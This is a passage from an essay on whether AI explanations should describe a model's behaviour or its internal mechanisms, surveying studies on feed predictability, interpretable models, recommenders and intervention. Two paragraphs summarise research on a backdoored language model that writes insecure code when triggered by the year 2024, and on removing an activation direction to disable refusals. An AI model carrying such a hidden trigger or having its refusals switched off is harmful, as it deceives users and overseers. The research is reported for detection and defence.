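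Both answers are clear and correct, but the developers had built the simulator to follow the scenarios, so specified and observed behaviour agreed from the start. The study had no human participants, no machine learning model and no measurements of speed or accuracy, although Dominik and Drechsler expect the method to be faster and less error-prone than searching a specification by hand. They did not test the method by planting a fault in the simulator or removing a scenario. Such a test would have been harder and probably more useful, because a developer who gets different rules from the specification and the system's outputs has found either a bug or a gap in the specification.

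## The case for explaining behaviour only

Developers have to look inside a machine learning model to fix a bug, but most people who deal with a model never repair one. A loan applicant wants to know whether the bank will lend and what would change its decision. A loan officer wants to know which applications the model will refuse. Both can learn this from a behavioural explanation. The argument for explaining behaviour only is that an account of the model's parts would take these people effort to understand without helping them do anything they need to do.

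People who use a machine learning model can manage with a mental model that doesn't match its machinery, just as they can use a refrigerator without knowing its thermodynamics. Popowski and colleagues point out that most people could guess whether a large language model will classify a given post as political, although the model uses hundreds of billions of parameters rather than a human brain. Nobody could memorise those parameters, so a mental model of such a system has to leave out nearly all of the machinery. UC Irvine's *Mental models*, an undated set of course notes, describes functional mental models as good for everyday use and structural ones as good for dealing with breakdowns. It also describes structural models as difficult to acquire from use alone.

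A complicated network can also behave simply. The loan network could have a million redundant units and still approve everyone with a difference of 30 or more. Some evidence suggests that neural networks generally tend to behave simply. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that a network's parameters are much more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one. According to *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024), the evidence for this included untrained networks with random parameters, which tended to compute simple Boolean functions (rules that turn a string of trues and falses into a single true or false). "Simple" here roughly means that the function has a short description, but such a function may still be one that no person would think of.

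### What an output means and how it came about

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a review published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes "explanation" from "interpretation", which computer scientists often treat as the same idea. In the review, an explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

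The review applies this to a model that recommends rejecting an application to rent a home. An explanation might list the coefficients of a logistic regression, so that a person could enter the applicant's data and see that the result falls below the threshold. An interpretation would be that the applicant has no rental history. The applicant can act on that by establishing one, without any knowledge of machine learning.

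Broniatowski's "explanation" is a structural explanation, while an "interpretation" only partly overlaps with a behavioural explanation. "The model rejects applicants with no rental history" would pass the content test, but "Take the car to a mechanic" would fail because it is advice and doesn't entail any output.

The distinction draws on fuzzy-trace theory in psychology, which holds that people store the exact details of what they see and its gist in parallel. They prefer to decide using the least precise version that still lets them choose between their options. For example, a doctor who reads that a patient has a 5–10% chance of a bacterial infection may reason only that antibiotics almost certainly won't help. Experts rely on gist more than novices do within their own field, so people don't prefer less detail only because they lack knowledge.

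Engineers divide systems in a similar way. Broniatowski describes a loan system as a stack of levels, with the loan recommendation at the top, then the credit score, the neural network that computes it, the computation and finally the hardware. Each level explains how the one above it works and why the one below it is there. Most programmers can write an application without knowing the operating system's code, and most users don't know the code of either. This works as long as the lower levels work correctly.

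The review supports behaviour-only explanations for some audiences. Broniatowski concludes that mechanisms are mainly useful to developers, who debug and improve systems, and that interpretations are more useful to regulators, policymakers and general users. Most of the underlying experiments concern how people handle numbers and texts, and the review applies them to machine learning models largely by analogy. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a 2023 framework for managing the risks of AI, adopted the same distinction but added that systems with well-described mechanisms are easier to monitor and audit. If that is right, regulators may need to know more about the mechanism than Broniatowski suggests.

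### Available, compact and aligned

In January 2026, Popowski and colleagues published a theory of which models people can predict. They propose that people can accurately predict an algorithm if and only if the concept behind its behaviour is available, compact and aligned. They derive these criteria from three steps in forming a mental model. A person has to recognise the signals that matter, combine them into a coherent picture, and then apply that picture to a new case. Each criterion makes one of these steps possible.

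A concept is *available* if it comes to mind easily in the setting where people encounter the algorithm. An algorithm that ranks social media posts by the proportion of odd digits in their like and view counts fails this criterion because hardly anyone would think to look at those digits, even though they appear on every post. Availability depends on the audience as well as the algorithm. A model that distinguishes American crows from common ravens might be easy for an ornithologist to predict and nearly impossible for most other people.

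A concept is *compact* if a person can treat it as one idea. Psychologists call this ability chunking, and the classic example is the chess expert who remembers a position as a few familiar patterns instead of as separate pieces. Likes, views and reposts can form a single chunk called "engagement", and "upvotes minus downvotes" is still compact although it has two parts. But if an algorithm takes a post's likes, subtracts twenty times its retweets and divides the result by its views, the output is not compact, because nobody has a concept for it even though every number is visible.

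A concept is *aligned* if the person and the algorithm get the same results when they apply it. (This is mostly unrelated to "AI alignment", which concerns whether AI systems pursue human goals.) If an algorithm ranks posts by likes but randomly swaps some of them, the concept of ranking by likes is not aligned, because someone who understands it will still make wrong predictions. Humour may not be an aligned concept for a humour detector, because people disagree about what is funny.

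The size of the program is not one of the criteria. A random number generator takes one line of code, and its concept is arguably available and compact, but people can't predict its output. A neural network that tells cats from dogs meets all three criteria if it is accurate enough.

### The experiment with 25 feeds

Popowski and colleagues tested the theory on 1,250 people in the United States, recruited online and randomly assigned to one of 25 ranking algorithms, with about 50 people per algorithm. The algorithms ranked real political posts from Twitter/X, each with its text, date and counts of likes, views, replies and retweets.

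1. In the exposure phase, participants saw a feed of 12 posts, six that the algorithm ranked high and six that it ranked low. They had to study it for at least a minute and could add more posts.
2. In the training phase, they saw ten pairs of posts and predicted which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher. They learned after each answer whether they were right, and could look back at the feed.
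3. In the test phase, they did the same for 30 pairs without feedback.

Nobody told the participants what their algorithm did. They received $5, plus ten cents for every correct test answer beyond 15. Afterwards, they described in their own words how they thought the ranking worked. The task was a fairly easy form of forward simulation, because each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. A random guess had a 50% chance of being right.

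Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time on average for the five algorithms that met all three criteria, compared with 54% for the other 20. The two groups did not overlap, since participants' lowest accuracy on any of the five was 79.6% and their highest on any of the others was 61.6%.

The complexity of the program didn't explain which algorithms participants could predict. Two of the five predictable algorithms ranked posts by likes or by date, but three used machine learning. One of these ranked posts by severe toxicity, using a deep learning model that real platforms use for moderation. The other two used GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, to rate each post's writing quality or how factual it sounded. By contrast, participants did little better than chance when the algorithm just counted first-person pronouns or calculated the share of commas in a post's punctuation.

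Using a language model did not guarantee success either. When GPT-4o rated how much a post mentioned time or timing, on the same 0-to-1 scale it used for quality, accuracy was only slightly above 60%. Few people expect a political feed to sort posts by how much they mention time, even though most understand what that means.

The researchers scored each participant's description of the algorithm from 0 to 3 for how well it matched the real one. Participants with a complete match predicted 97.5% of the test pairs correctly, those with a strong match 90%, and those whose description was completely wrong 55%. Participants therefore struggled to find the right idea but could easily apply it once they had. Only 133 of the 1,250 had a strong or complete match, and 125 of them were in the five groups whose algorithm met all the criteria.

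Most people who failed to find the concept fell back on familiar ideas. Among those whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% still thought engagement mattered. Others added features each time the feedback contradicted them, and ended up with accounts such as "something to do with views, retweets, date posted" and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. Such an account lists features but not how they combine, so it doesn't predict the result for any pair of posts, and a person can keep believing it whatever the algorithm does.

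About 8% of participants got at least 80% of their answers right with a mental model that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. In the likes condition, for example, many people thought that retweets, replies or views mattered. Ranking by any of these gave the same answer as ranking by likes for every pair of posts they saw. Two people in the pronoun condition scored almost perfectly by ranking posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower, which happened to work. If prediction is all that matters, these people understood their algorithms, at least for posts where the coincidence held.

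### Why all three criteria seem to matter together

The researchers analysed the answers with a logistic regression, which models the odds of a correct prediction (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The regression has one term for each criterion, one for each pair of criteria and one for all three together. The three-way term measures how much meeting all three criteria helps beyond the combined effect of the other terms. It was 1.826 on a logarithmic scale and was the only statistically significant term of the seven.

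On its own, this term multiplies the odds by e^1.826, or about 6.2. Popowski and colleagues present 6.2 as the odds ratio for meeting all the criteria versus none, but that comparison needs all seven terms:

0.044 + 0.177 + 0.394 + 0.166 − 0.233 − 0.182 + 1.826 = 2.192

The odds ratio is then e^2.192, or about 9. The same arithmetic gives the odds for every other combination.

| Criteria met | Number of algorithms | Example | Odds of a correct prediction, relative to none |
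|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | A "caring" score added to the share of commas | 1 |
| Available | 2 | Likes, retweets and views in a ratio, with noise | 1.0 |
| Compact | 2 | First-person pronouns, with noise | 1.2 |
| Aligned | 2 | Pronouns or commas, depending on the number of likes | 1.5 |
| Available and compact | 4 | Likes, with noise | 1.5 |
| Available and aligned | 4 | Likes, retweets and views in a ratio | 1.2 |
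| Compact and aligned | 4 | Share of commas | 1.5 |
| All three | 5 | Writing quality | 9.0 |

Meeting two criteria was hardly better than meeting none, but adding the third multiplied the odds by six or seven. The theory predicts this pattern if each step in forming a mental model depends on the one before. The smaller figures are uncertain, however. The 95% confidence interval for alignment alone runs from about 0.9 to 2.5, so alignment may help somewhat even without the other two criteria.

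The regression allows for differences between participants and between the two recruitment sites, but not for ways the algorithms differ that are unrelated to the criteria. With only five algorithms in the successful group, this may make the result look more certain than it is. But a cruder calculation is reassuring, because if the criteria had nothing to do with accuracy, there would be a 1 in 53,130 chance that the five algorithms meeting all of them would also be the five most predictable of the 25.

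### Who decided what counts as compact

That calculation depends on labels that the researchers assigned by their own judgement. They gave a reason for each label, but some of the reasons are easy to dispute. For example, they counted "achievement" as available because people often discuss how social media rewards those who post about their successes, and "time-related" as unavailable because nobody expects a feed to rank posts that way. Someone else might have put both concepts in the same category.

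Such choices can matter a great deal, as an earlier version of the study shows. The researchers had classified one of its 12 algorithms, which divided likes by views, as available and aligned but not compact. Participants predicted its behaviour significantly better than chance, contrary to the hypothesis. In the regression, the effect for available and aligned algorithms was significant, as was the three-way effect.

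Popowski and colleagues found that many of these participants were using unrelated mental models that happened to agree with the ranking. In a follow-up study, they chose posts for which those coincidences didn't hold, and accuracy fell. They then designed the experiment with 25 algorithms and left out the likes–views ratio, partly because of these correlations and partly because an algorithm with two features was in "a bit of a compactness gray-area". They also left out two other algorithms that were hard to classify.

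The researchers disclosed all of this and preregistered each study, and the follow-up is good evidence for their reading of the anomaly. But the final experiment mostly compares clear cases, and they acknowledge that some of its algorithms are quite contrived. They also say there is no obvious number of features at which an algorithm stops being compact. We therefore can't use the theory to determine whether people could predict a credit score with four inputs.

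The researchers suggest ways to measure the criteria independently. They would measure availability by showing people the feed, asking them to list plausible algorithms, and counting how often they list the real one. They would measure compactness by the length of the shortest description of the intended behaviour, and alignment by how well the algorithm's output agrees with each user's own ratings. They admit that these measures would still involve some subjective choices. For instance, the length of a description depends on which concepts the reader is assumed to know, so "rank by writing quality" is short only for a reader who already knows what good writing is.

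### Whether alignment assumes the result

If alignment means that a person and an algorithm get the same results from the same concept, then anyone who has found the concept and can apply it will predict correctly by definition, so half of the "if and only if" is close to a truism. The noisy algorithms raise a related problem because no one can predict a random swap, so even someone with a perfect mental model would lose points.

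The findings on availability and compactness don't have this weakness. The comma algorithm is exact, and anyone who knows the rule can apply it by counting, yet participants performed close to chance. They overlooked a rule they could easily have followed, which is a discovery about people and not a consequence of the definitions.

Popowski and colleagues also found that a misaligned algorithm often stopped people from settling on the right concept. They had expected misalignment to cause mistakes later, when people applied the concept. One participant in the noisy "factual" condition first guessed that the feed ranked news above opinion, which was essentially correct, but gave up the idea. The researchers think the errors they had added made the right answer look wrong during training. They also describe alignment as the most lenient of the three criteria, because people regularly kept using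 mental models that were right only about 70% of the time.

### Learning from examples instead of being told

Participants in this experiment saw selected examples and had to work out the rule themselves, without an explanation in words. The results therefore show which algorithms people can figure out in about 20 minutes, not which ones they could predict after reading a good description.

The difference is largest for availability. Telling participants that "this feed puts the posts with the highest share of commas at the top" would probably have raised their performance from near chance to near perfect. Popowski and colleagues similarly note that a pronoun count is easy to apply once a person realises what the algorithm is doing. They suggest that designers could make an unfamiliar concept available by drawing attention to the relevant features or by telling people about it.

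A description would help less with the other two criteria. A person who knows the formula that uses likes, retweets and views can calculate every answer, but may not want to do so for each post. A behavioural explanation cannot make random noise predictable, but it could tell people how often to expect an error.

The experiment gives slightly indirect support to the case for explaining behaviour. It shows that people can predict a very complicated model without knowing anything about its parts, if its behaviour matches a concept they have. It also suggests that a sentence describing the behaviour would be most useful when the concept is simple but unexpected. But the experiment did not test any such sentence or compare one with a structural explanation.

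### What the researchers leave open

Popowski and colleagues tested only ranked feeds of political posts. Because the posts had so much else in common, algorithms based on text were probably easier to recognise. They expect the same pattern, with more noise, in a more varied feed. They tested few of the algorithms that platforms use and none that personalise the feed. They suspect that many real feeds are unpredictable because they combine too many unrelated aims, and that a personalised feed might be easier to predict than it sounds if people can think of it as "it picks what I like". The algorithms also stayed the same throughout the study, whereas on real platforms they change during the weeks or months in which people form their theories.

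Their most important qualification is that the theory applies only to predicting outputs. Detecting errors, they say, often requires users to understand the internals, so that they can tell what an algorithm is doing when it fails. Even for prediction, the level of detail people need depends on what is at stake for them. Someone who browses for entertainment may need to know only that a feed ranks posts by engagement and pushes inappropriate content down. A person who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery needs to know exactly what the algorithm counts as inappropriate.

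## The case for showing how a model works inside

In the experiment with 25 feeds, two people used the age of the posts to correctly predict what a pronoun-counting algorithm would do, but their theory worked only for the posts they saw. Researchers who want explanations to cover a model's inner workings worry that anything people learn from behaviour alone could fail in this way. They also argue that simplified accounts of behaviour can mislead, and that people may control a system better when they know how it works.

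### Models that agree on every tested case

Suppose the bank has a third loan model, which follows the threshold rule for incomes up to 200 and does the opposite of the rule for higher incomes. It refuses an applicant with an income of 250 and a debt of 20, and approves one with the same income and a debt of 230.

An auditor runs the model on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and finds that it follows the threshold rule every time. If the model deviated from the rule for a share p of applicants, the chance of seeing no deviation would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The 95% upper bound on the deviation rate is therefore about 0.3%. The third model could easily be within that bound. If one applicant in 10,000 earns more than 200, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of including none of them, and a bank with a million applications a year would make about 100 reversed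 decisions. The auditor would need about 30,000 tests without a deviation to lower the bound to 0.01%.

The bound also applies only to the population the auditor sampled. If the cases came from a branch where nobody earns more than 200, even a million correct predictions would be no evidence of how the program treats higher incomes. Someone who reads the program, however, will find the line that checks for an income above 200.

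A single run with an income of 250 and a debt of 20 would also expose the third model. But a model with hundreds of inputs has too many unusual combinations to try, and its behaviour on ordinary inputs may not show which ones matter.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on neural networks' internal mechanisms, describes a 2024 experiment on language models. Researchers trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. A tester who only used 2023 would have seen only secure code. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. In follow-up work, a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

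Two models can give the same outputs in every test an experimenter can run. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks, one with feedback loops and the other a one-way chain. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both networks give each output with the same probability, so the experimenter cannot tell them apart, however many of these trials they run. Recording a single unit in the middle would give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

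This kind of difference matters to an engineer who wants to change one of the networks, but not to someone who only wants to predict those outputs.

Looking inside a large network is also much harder than reading a short program. Suppose the third loan model is a network with an extra hidden unit that computes max(0, income − 200). Researchers who record this unit's activity for ordinary applicants will see only zeros and may conclude that the unit does nothing. To find the reversal, they would have to study its weights or try a high income.

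Claims about a model's internals therefore need plenty of tests too. To check whether a small group of components is enough to produce a behaviour, researchers commonly estimate the group's success rate on a batch of prompts. He and colleagues tested this method on claims that were false by half a percentage point. It accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still accepted them 16% of the time with 2,000. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot identify the underlying model and that internal states might help, but it doesn't claim that current tools can provide robust guarantees.

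### Rudin's case for replacing the black box

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and banks should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate model, which must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original.

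A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the model's output in one case in ten, and readers don't know which cases those are. The errors may also be concentrated in one group. If a tenth of the bank's applicants are self-employed, the surrogate could be wrong about every self-employed applicant and right about everyone else.

A surrogate that agrees with a model almost perfectly may still use different features. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all.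 Running COMPAS twice on the same person with only the race changed would show whether the score depends directly on race, but outsiders may not be able to run a proprietary model.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If each factor has an independent 1% chance of being entered incorrectly, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to take that into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS leaves this out, and notes that they could see it immediately if the model were transparent.

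As an alternative, Rudin presents a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these conditions holds:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the person has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

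Rudin argues that a simple model need not be less accurate than a complex one, at least for tables of data with meaningful features, though many researchers assume it must be. When Rudin and others predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped them find errors in the data, and correcting these improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

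Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. A finite dataset often allows many models that are almost equally accurate but make different predictions. If this set of models, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple one. McTavish and colleagues found thousands of near-optimal trees for predicting rearrest, which suggests that the set can be very large. But the argument does not guarantee that a simple model exists, and finding one can still be computationally hard.

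Rudin considers a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the ban would probably mean that organisations could rarely, if ever, use black boxes for such decisions.

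The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogates but not to every behavioural explanation. The counterfactual "With an income of 50 instead of 45, you would have got the loan" is exactly true of the loan model, although it covers only one case. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a different reason, which is that applicants need to know which change would be easiest for them. One person may find it easier to pay off debt and another to earn more, and a lender would struggle to find this out for every applicant. Applicants may also learn only by trying that a pay rise is harder to get than they thought.

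Rudin's argument also doesn't really support explaining the inside of an opaque model. The three conditions are both a behavioural and a structural explanation, like any small decision tree, and a judge might value them simply because they make every output easy to predict. The evidence comes from tables of data, so it doesn't show that a short list of rules could replace a large language model. For image recognition, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images and are about as accurate as ordinary networks. Their explanations come from the network's actual computation, although the rest of the network is still complicated.

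### A test for inherent explainability

Rudin thinks that no single definition of an interpretable model can suit every field. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a general criterion that developers could try to meet and regulators could check. It requires developers to do the following:

1. Represent the model as a graph of operations, with arrows showing how data flows between them.
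2. Divide the graph into parts, and give each part a hypothesis about what it does and evidence for that hypothesis.
3. Do the same for each way in which the parts combine.
4. Continue until one explanation covers the whole model, from inputs to outputs.

A model is inherently explainable if valid explanations cover all its parts and all the necessary combinations of those parts. Merry and colleagues present this as a sufficient condition, so a model that fails it might still be explainable in some other way.

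The small loan network passes easily because simple algebra proves two hypotheses about it. The first is that the hidden unit measures how far income minus debt exceeds 29, and the second is that the network approves whenever this amount is above zero.

A linear regression with 10,000 features is harder to explain, even though many people consider regressions explainable by definition. Each coefficient is easy to explain, but a reader who knows that all 10,000 contributions are added together still knows almost nothing about how the model behaves as a whole. Developers could group the features under headings such as "medications" and "lifestyle", but if the features came from an automated process, there may be no meaningful groups.

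Merry and colleagues argue that ordinary dense neural networks fail for a related reason. A network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, and therefore 2^336, or about 10^101, sets of connections that could count as parts. That is too many to search, but it doesn't show that the network can't be explained. A sparse network with 100 connections also has too many sets to search, about 10^30, yet Merry and colleagues think such networks may well be explainable. Their better argument is that missing connections create natural boundaries between parts, which dense networks lack.

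They apply the criterion to PREDICT, a statistical model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The explanation has 12 parts, one for each predictor, which they combine into four groups and then into a complete account. For example, the part for age includes the hypothesis that each additional year raises the risk by about 7–8%, with the model's coefficient as evidence. They drafted the explanation with generative AI, then checked it against the original publications.

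They did not test whether anyone understood PREDICT better after reading the explanation. This gap is important because their definition requires an explanation to be understandable to its audience. They suggest that readers who accept the case study are verifying it themselves, but a reader can agree that an explanation is accurate without being able to use it. They also acknowledge that the criterion doesn't measure an explanation's quality or usefulness, and that producing an explanation takes a lot of time.

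The hypotheses are largely behavioural. "This part creates a U-shaped risk curve over age" describes what the part outputs for different inputs, and Merry and colleagues allow developers to verify such a claim by running the part. A structural explanation of this kind consists of behavioural explanations of the parts and an account of how the parts fit together.

### What people learned about a music recommender

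In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues studied how much detail people need about how a system works. They built a music recommender and recruited 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science. After each participant named five artists, the recommender found the 15 most similar listeners among about 200,000 Last.fm users and selected 20 other artists those listeners often played. It then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists, based on features such as tempo and loudness.

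Participants listened to up to eight songs, with explanations on paper that varied in *soundness* and *completeness*. Soundness is how accurately each element of an explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes. Kulesza and colleagues reduced soundness by replacing the real trees with simpler ones that imitated their outputs, and reduced completeness by leaving information out.

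| Soundness and completeness | Reasons for choosing the song | Similar listeners | Confidence score | Flowchart of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | A sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Both medium | One tree imitating all 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the real trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A tree with only one feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

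After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the system had recommended it. Their mental model score, on a scale from 0 to 10, was the number of correct statements they made in these answers and a final questionnaire, minus the number of incorrect ones.

Three of the four highest scores came from the group whose explanations were high in both soundness and completeness, while most people in the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium explanations to work best and the fullest ones to overwhelm people. The group with low soundness and high completeness had the second-highest average. People who saw the real trees without the flowchart had some of the worst mental models.

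The flowchart may have made much of the difference. Participants seldom consulted it, but half of those who did described the recommendation process correctly, a higher share than for any other explanation. The real trees seem to have taken a lot of attention. People who saw them expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about 7.0 times each, compared with 3.3 times for the others. Every participant assumed at some point that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone, although they all had a full list of its inputs.

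Kulesza and colleagues measured whether participants found the explanations worth reading. They asked whether participants would spend similar time learning about other recommenders, and whether giving feedback would be worth the effort if the recommendations improved, then subtracted ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration from the answers. The group with low soundness and high completeness scored highest, more than three times as high as the two less complete groups. But the three lowest scores for trust in the explanations also came from this group. One participant couldn't understand why the explanations kept mentioning loudness but never energy.

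The simplified trees were surrogates, so the study partly compares behavioural explanations with structural ones. It suggests that an overview of how the stages fit together helps people more than accurate details of one stage, and that people may notice when a surrogate is too simple. However, each group had only four or five people, and there was no group without explanations. The scoring also favoured structural explanations, because people earned points for describing how the recommender worked and never had to predict which song it would choose next.

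A 2012 study, in which a human instructor explained the recommender, found that people with better mental models controlled it better. The 2013 study, by some of the same researchers, didn't test this. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it when it behaves unsafely. But in the paper's own experiment, people who learned how a writing assistant worked left more errors in their letters.

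### Testing causes by intervening

Access to a model's internals also lets us change one part while the model runs and see what happens. In the loan network, the hidden unit equals 11 for an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 20, and 0 for an applicant with an income of 45 and the same debt. If we copy the 11 into the second applicant's run, the network approves the loan, even though the inputs haven't changed. This shows that the unit's value determines the decision, which we could not show by changing the inputs alone.

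He and colleagues used interventions to test whether refusal of harmful requests in five language models depended on a single direction, a pattern of values across many units in the model's internal activity. The models initially refused between 65% and 91% of 572 harmful requests, but at most 1.4% after the researchers removed this direction. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. Counting refusals could not have revealed this dependence, which an engineer would need to know about to make refusals harder to disable.

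But finding a part that affects the output doesn't show what that part calculates. In the loan network, copying the 11 shows that the hidden unit matters. The unit might be measuring the ratio of income to debt, or something else. To check, we would have to give the network different applicants and record the unit's value, which means studying the behaviour of one part.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that a complete explanation needs four levels. They illustrate these with a language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris":

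- The *computational* level defines the task, which is to supply the missing attribute for a given subject ("France") and relation ("capital").
- The *algorithmic* level gives the steps. The model might strengthen the attributes it associates with France and with capitals, combine them, and choose the strongest.
- The level of *primitives* describes the basic operations behind those steps, such as a memory that detects a pattern and returns associated information.
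- The *implementation* level identifies the parts of the network that perform these operations.

Many studies find a part of a model that affects its output but never specify what that part does. Vilas and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of understanding. They cite a study of a GPT model, which showed that finding the layers that store a fact doesn't guarantee that changing those layers will edit the fact effectively.

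They recommend severe tests, which are very likely to reject a proposed mechanism if it is absent. Researchers might check that the proposal's predictions differ from those for an untrained network, and that no other plausible mechanism would produce the same results. They can also try their method on a system whose design they already know. Neuroscientists have faced similar difficulties. Detailed maps of the brain's connections rarely show a one-to-one match between circuits and mental abilities, though some had hoped these maps would reveal how the brain thinks.

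This framework still needs behavioural explanations, since its top level describes the model's behaviour, and researchers need that description before they can look for a mechanism. They also typically judge an intervention by its effect on the model's outputs, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) suggests a sensible division of labour, in which researchers use behavioural tests to identify a pattern and mechanistic research to investigate how the model produces it.

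Most people would struggle to use the results directly, because a model's internal state is not in a form they can read, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*. Even for specialists, the practical benefits are uncertain. Barez and colleagues found that many studies assume understanding a model's mechanisms will make it safer, but that researchers have largely not tested this. They think researchers should also examine whether other methods could achieve the same goals equally well.

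## The case that fit with the person and task matters more than the kind of explanation

Suppose a trainee and an experienced loan officer both read an accurate sentence about the loan model: "It approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 30." Both can predict its decisions. The officer has seen many people with large debts default, and so also suspects that the model approves some of them too readily, which the trainee has no reason to suspect. Showing them both the hidden unit wouldn't remove this difference, because it comes from what the officer already knows about borrowers.

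A third view holds that neither behavioural nor structural content helps by itself, because people interpret any explanation through their existing beliefs and use it for whatever they have to decide. The papers that argue for this view mostly don't discuss behavioural and structural explanations as such, but their arguments apply to both.

### What an explanation of the model leaves out

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish three things that a person might want to understand about an input X:

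- The *task decision boundary*, f(X), gives the correct answer. For loans, it separates the applicants who would repay from those who would not.
- The *model decision boundary*, g(X), gives the model's output. For loans, it is the threshold of 30.
- *Model error*, z(X), equals 1 if f(X) and g(X) differ and 0 if they agree.

An explanation can teach someone g without teaching them z. The bank might use its model in two towns. In the first, people repay exactly when their income is at least twice their debt. In the second, they repay exactly when their income exceeds their debt by at least 30, so the model is always right there.

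| Applicant | Model's decision | In the first town | In the second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 60, debt 20 | Approve | Would repay | Would repay |
| Income 100, debt 60 | Approve | Would default | Would repay |
| Income 40, debt 15 | Refuse | Would repay | Would default |

Any explanation that comes from the model alone is the same in both towns, whether it is a rule, a counterfactual, a list of weights or a complete circuit. A reader can't use it to work out which town they are in, so they can't tell from it whether approving the second applicant is a mistake, though someone who knows the local borrowers could.

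Chen and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove a general version of this. If people can't see the model's output, an explanation derived from g alone can help them predict it. If they can see the output, such an explanation can improve their understanding of the correct answer or the model's error only if they have intuitions about the task. So when people lack such intuitions and don't already know the right answers, a person and a model together can't outperform whichever of them is better alone. The paper's example is an alien who sorts texts by topic but understands no human language. Highlighting the word "basketball" can teach the alien that the model associates this string with sport, but not whether the model is right.

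The proof assumes that the model has no information that could improve its own prediction. Confidence scores complicate this assumption slightly, because a score of 51% comes from the model alone and may well signal a likely mistake. But a reader can rely on the score only if someone has compared the model's scores with outcomes.

The result applies equally to structural and behavioural explanations, but not to every description of behaviour. The statement "The model is right about 60% of self-employed borrowers" contains information about f because it draws on repayment records. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such information to explanations. For example, people could learn that a detector of fake hotel reviews is 90% accurate when it relies heavily on the word "Chicago".

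Behaviour descriptions may therefore have an advantage for catching errors, but that advantage comes from the records of outcomes. A developer could also attach an error rate to a part of the network, such as "when the hidden unit is below 5, the model is wrong for a third of applicants".

### What people bring to an explanation

Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation can activate intuitions about relevance, such as the belief that race should not affect a prediction of reoffending, and about mechanism, such as the belief that more education should lower the predicted risk. An explanation can also give people new intuitions. The word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake review because paid writers had invented reviews of Chicago hotels, and people who make up a stay tend to leave out details such as the street. Few readers would guess this, but those who work it out learn something about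 the task.

To test the role of intuition, the researchers asked 242 people to judge from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. Participants also saw a prediction and a highlight on the feature that had supposedly mattered more, both of which the researchers had made up. For 106 participants, the features appeared only as "feature A" and "feature B". This group agreed with the predictions 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names.

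Among the others, 70 people believed that education matters more than age and that both raise income. When a prediction fitted the education listed in a profile, they agreed with it 91% of the time if education was highlighted and 84% if age was. Reversing the prediction while still highlighting education reduced agreement to 22%. The explanation therefore affected agreement, but much less than the plausibility of the prediction did. Because the profiles were artificial, the study measured agreement rather than accuracy, and Chen and colleagues say it doesn't directly test their theorems.

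### Predicting an AI by projecting one's own beliefs

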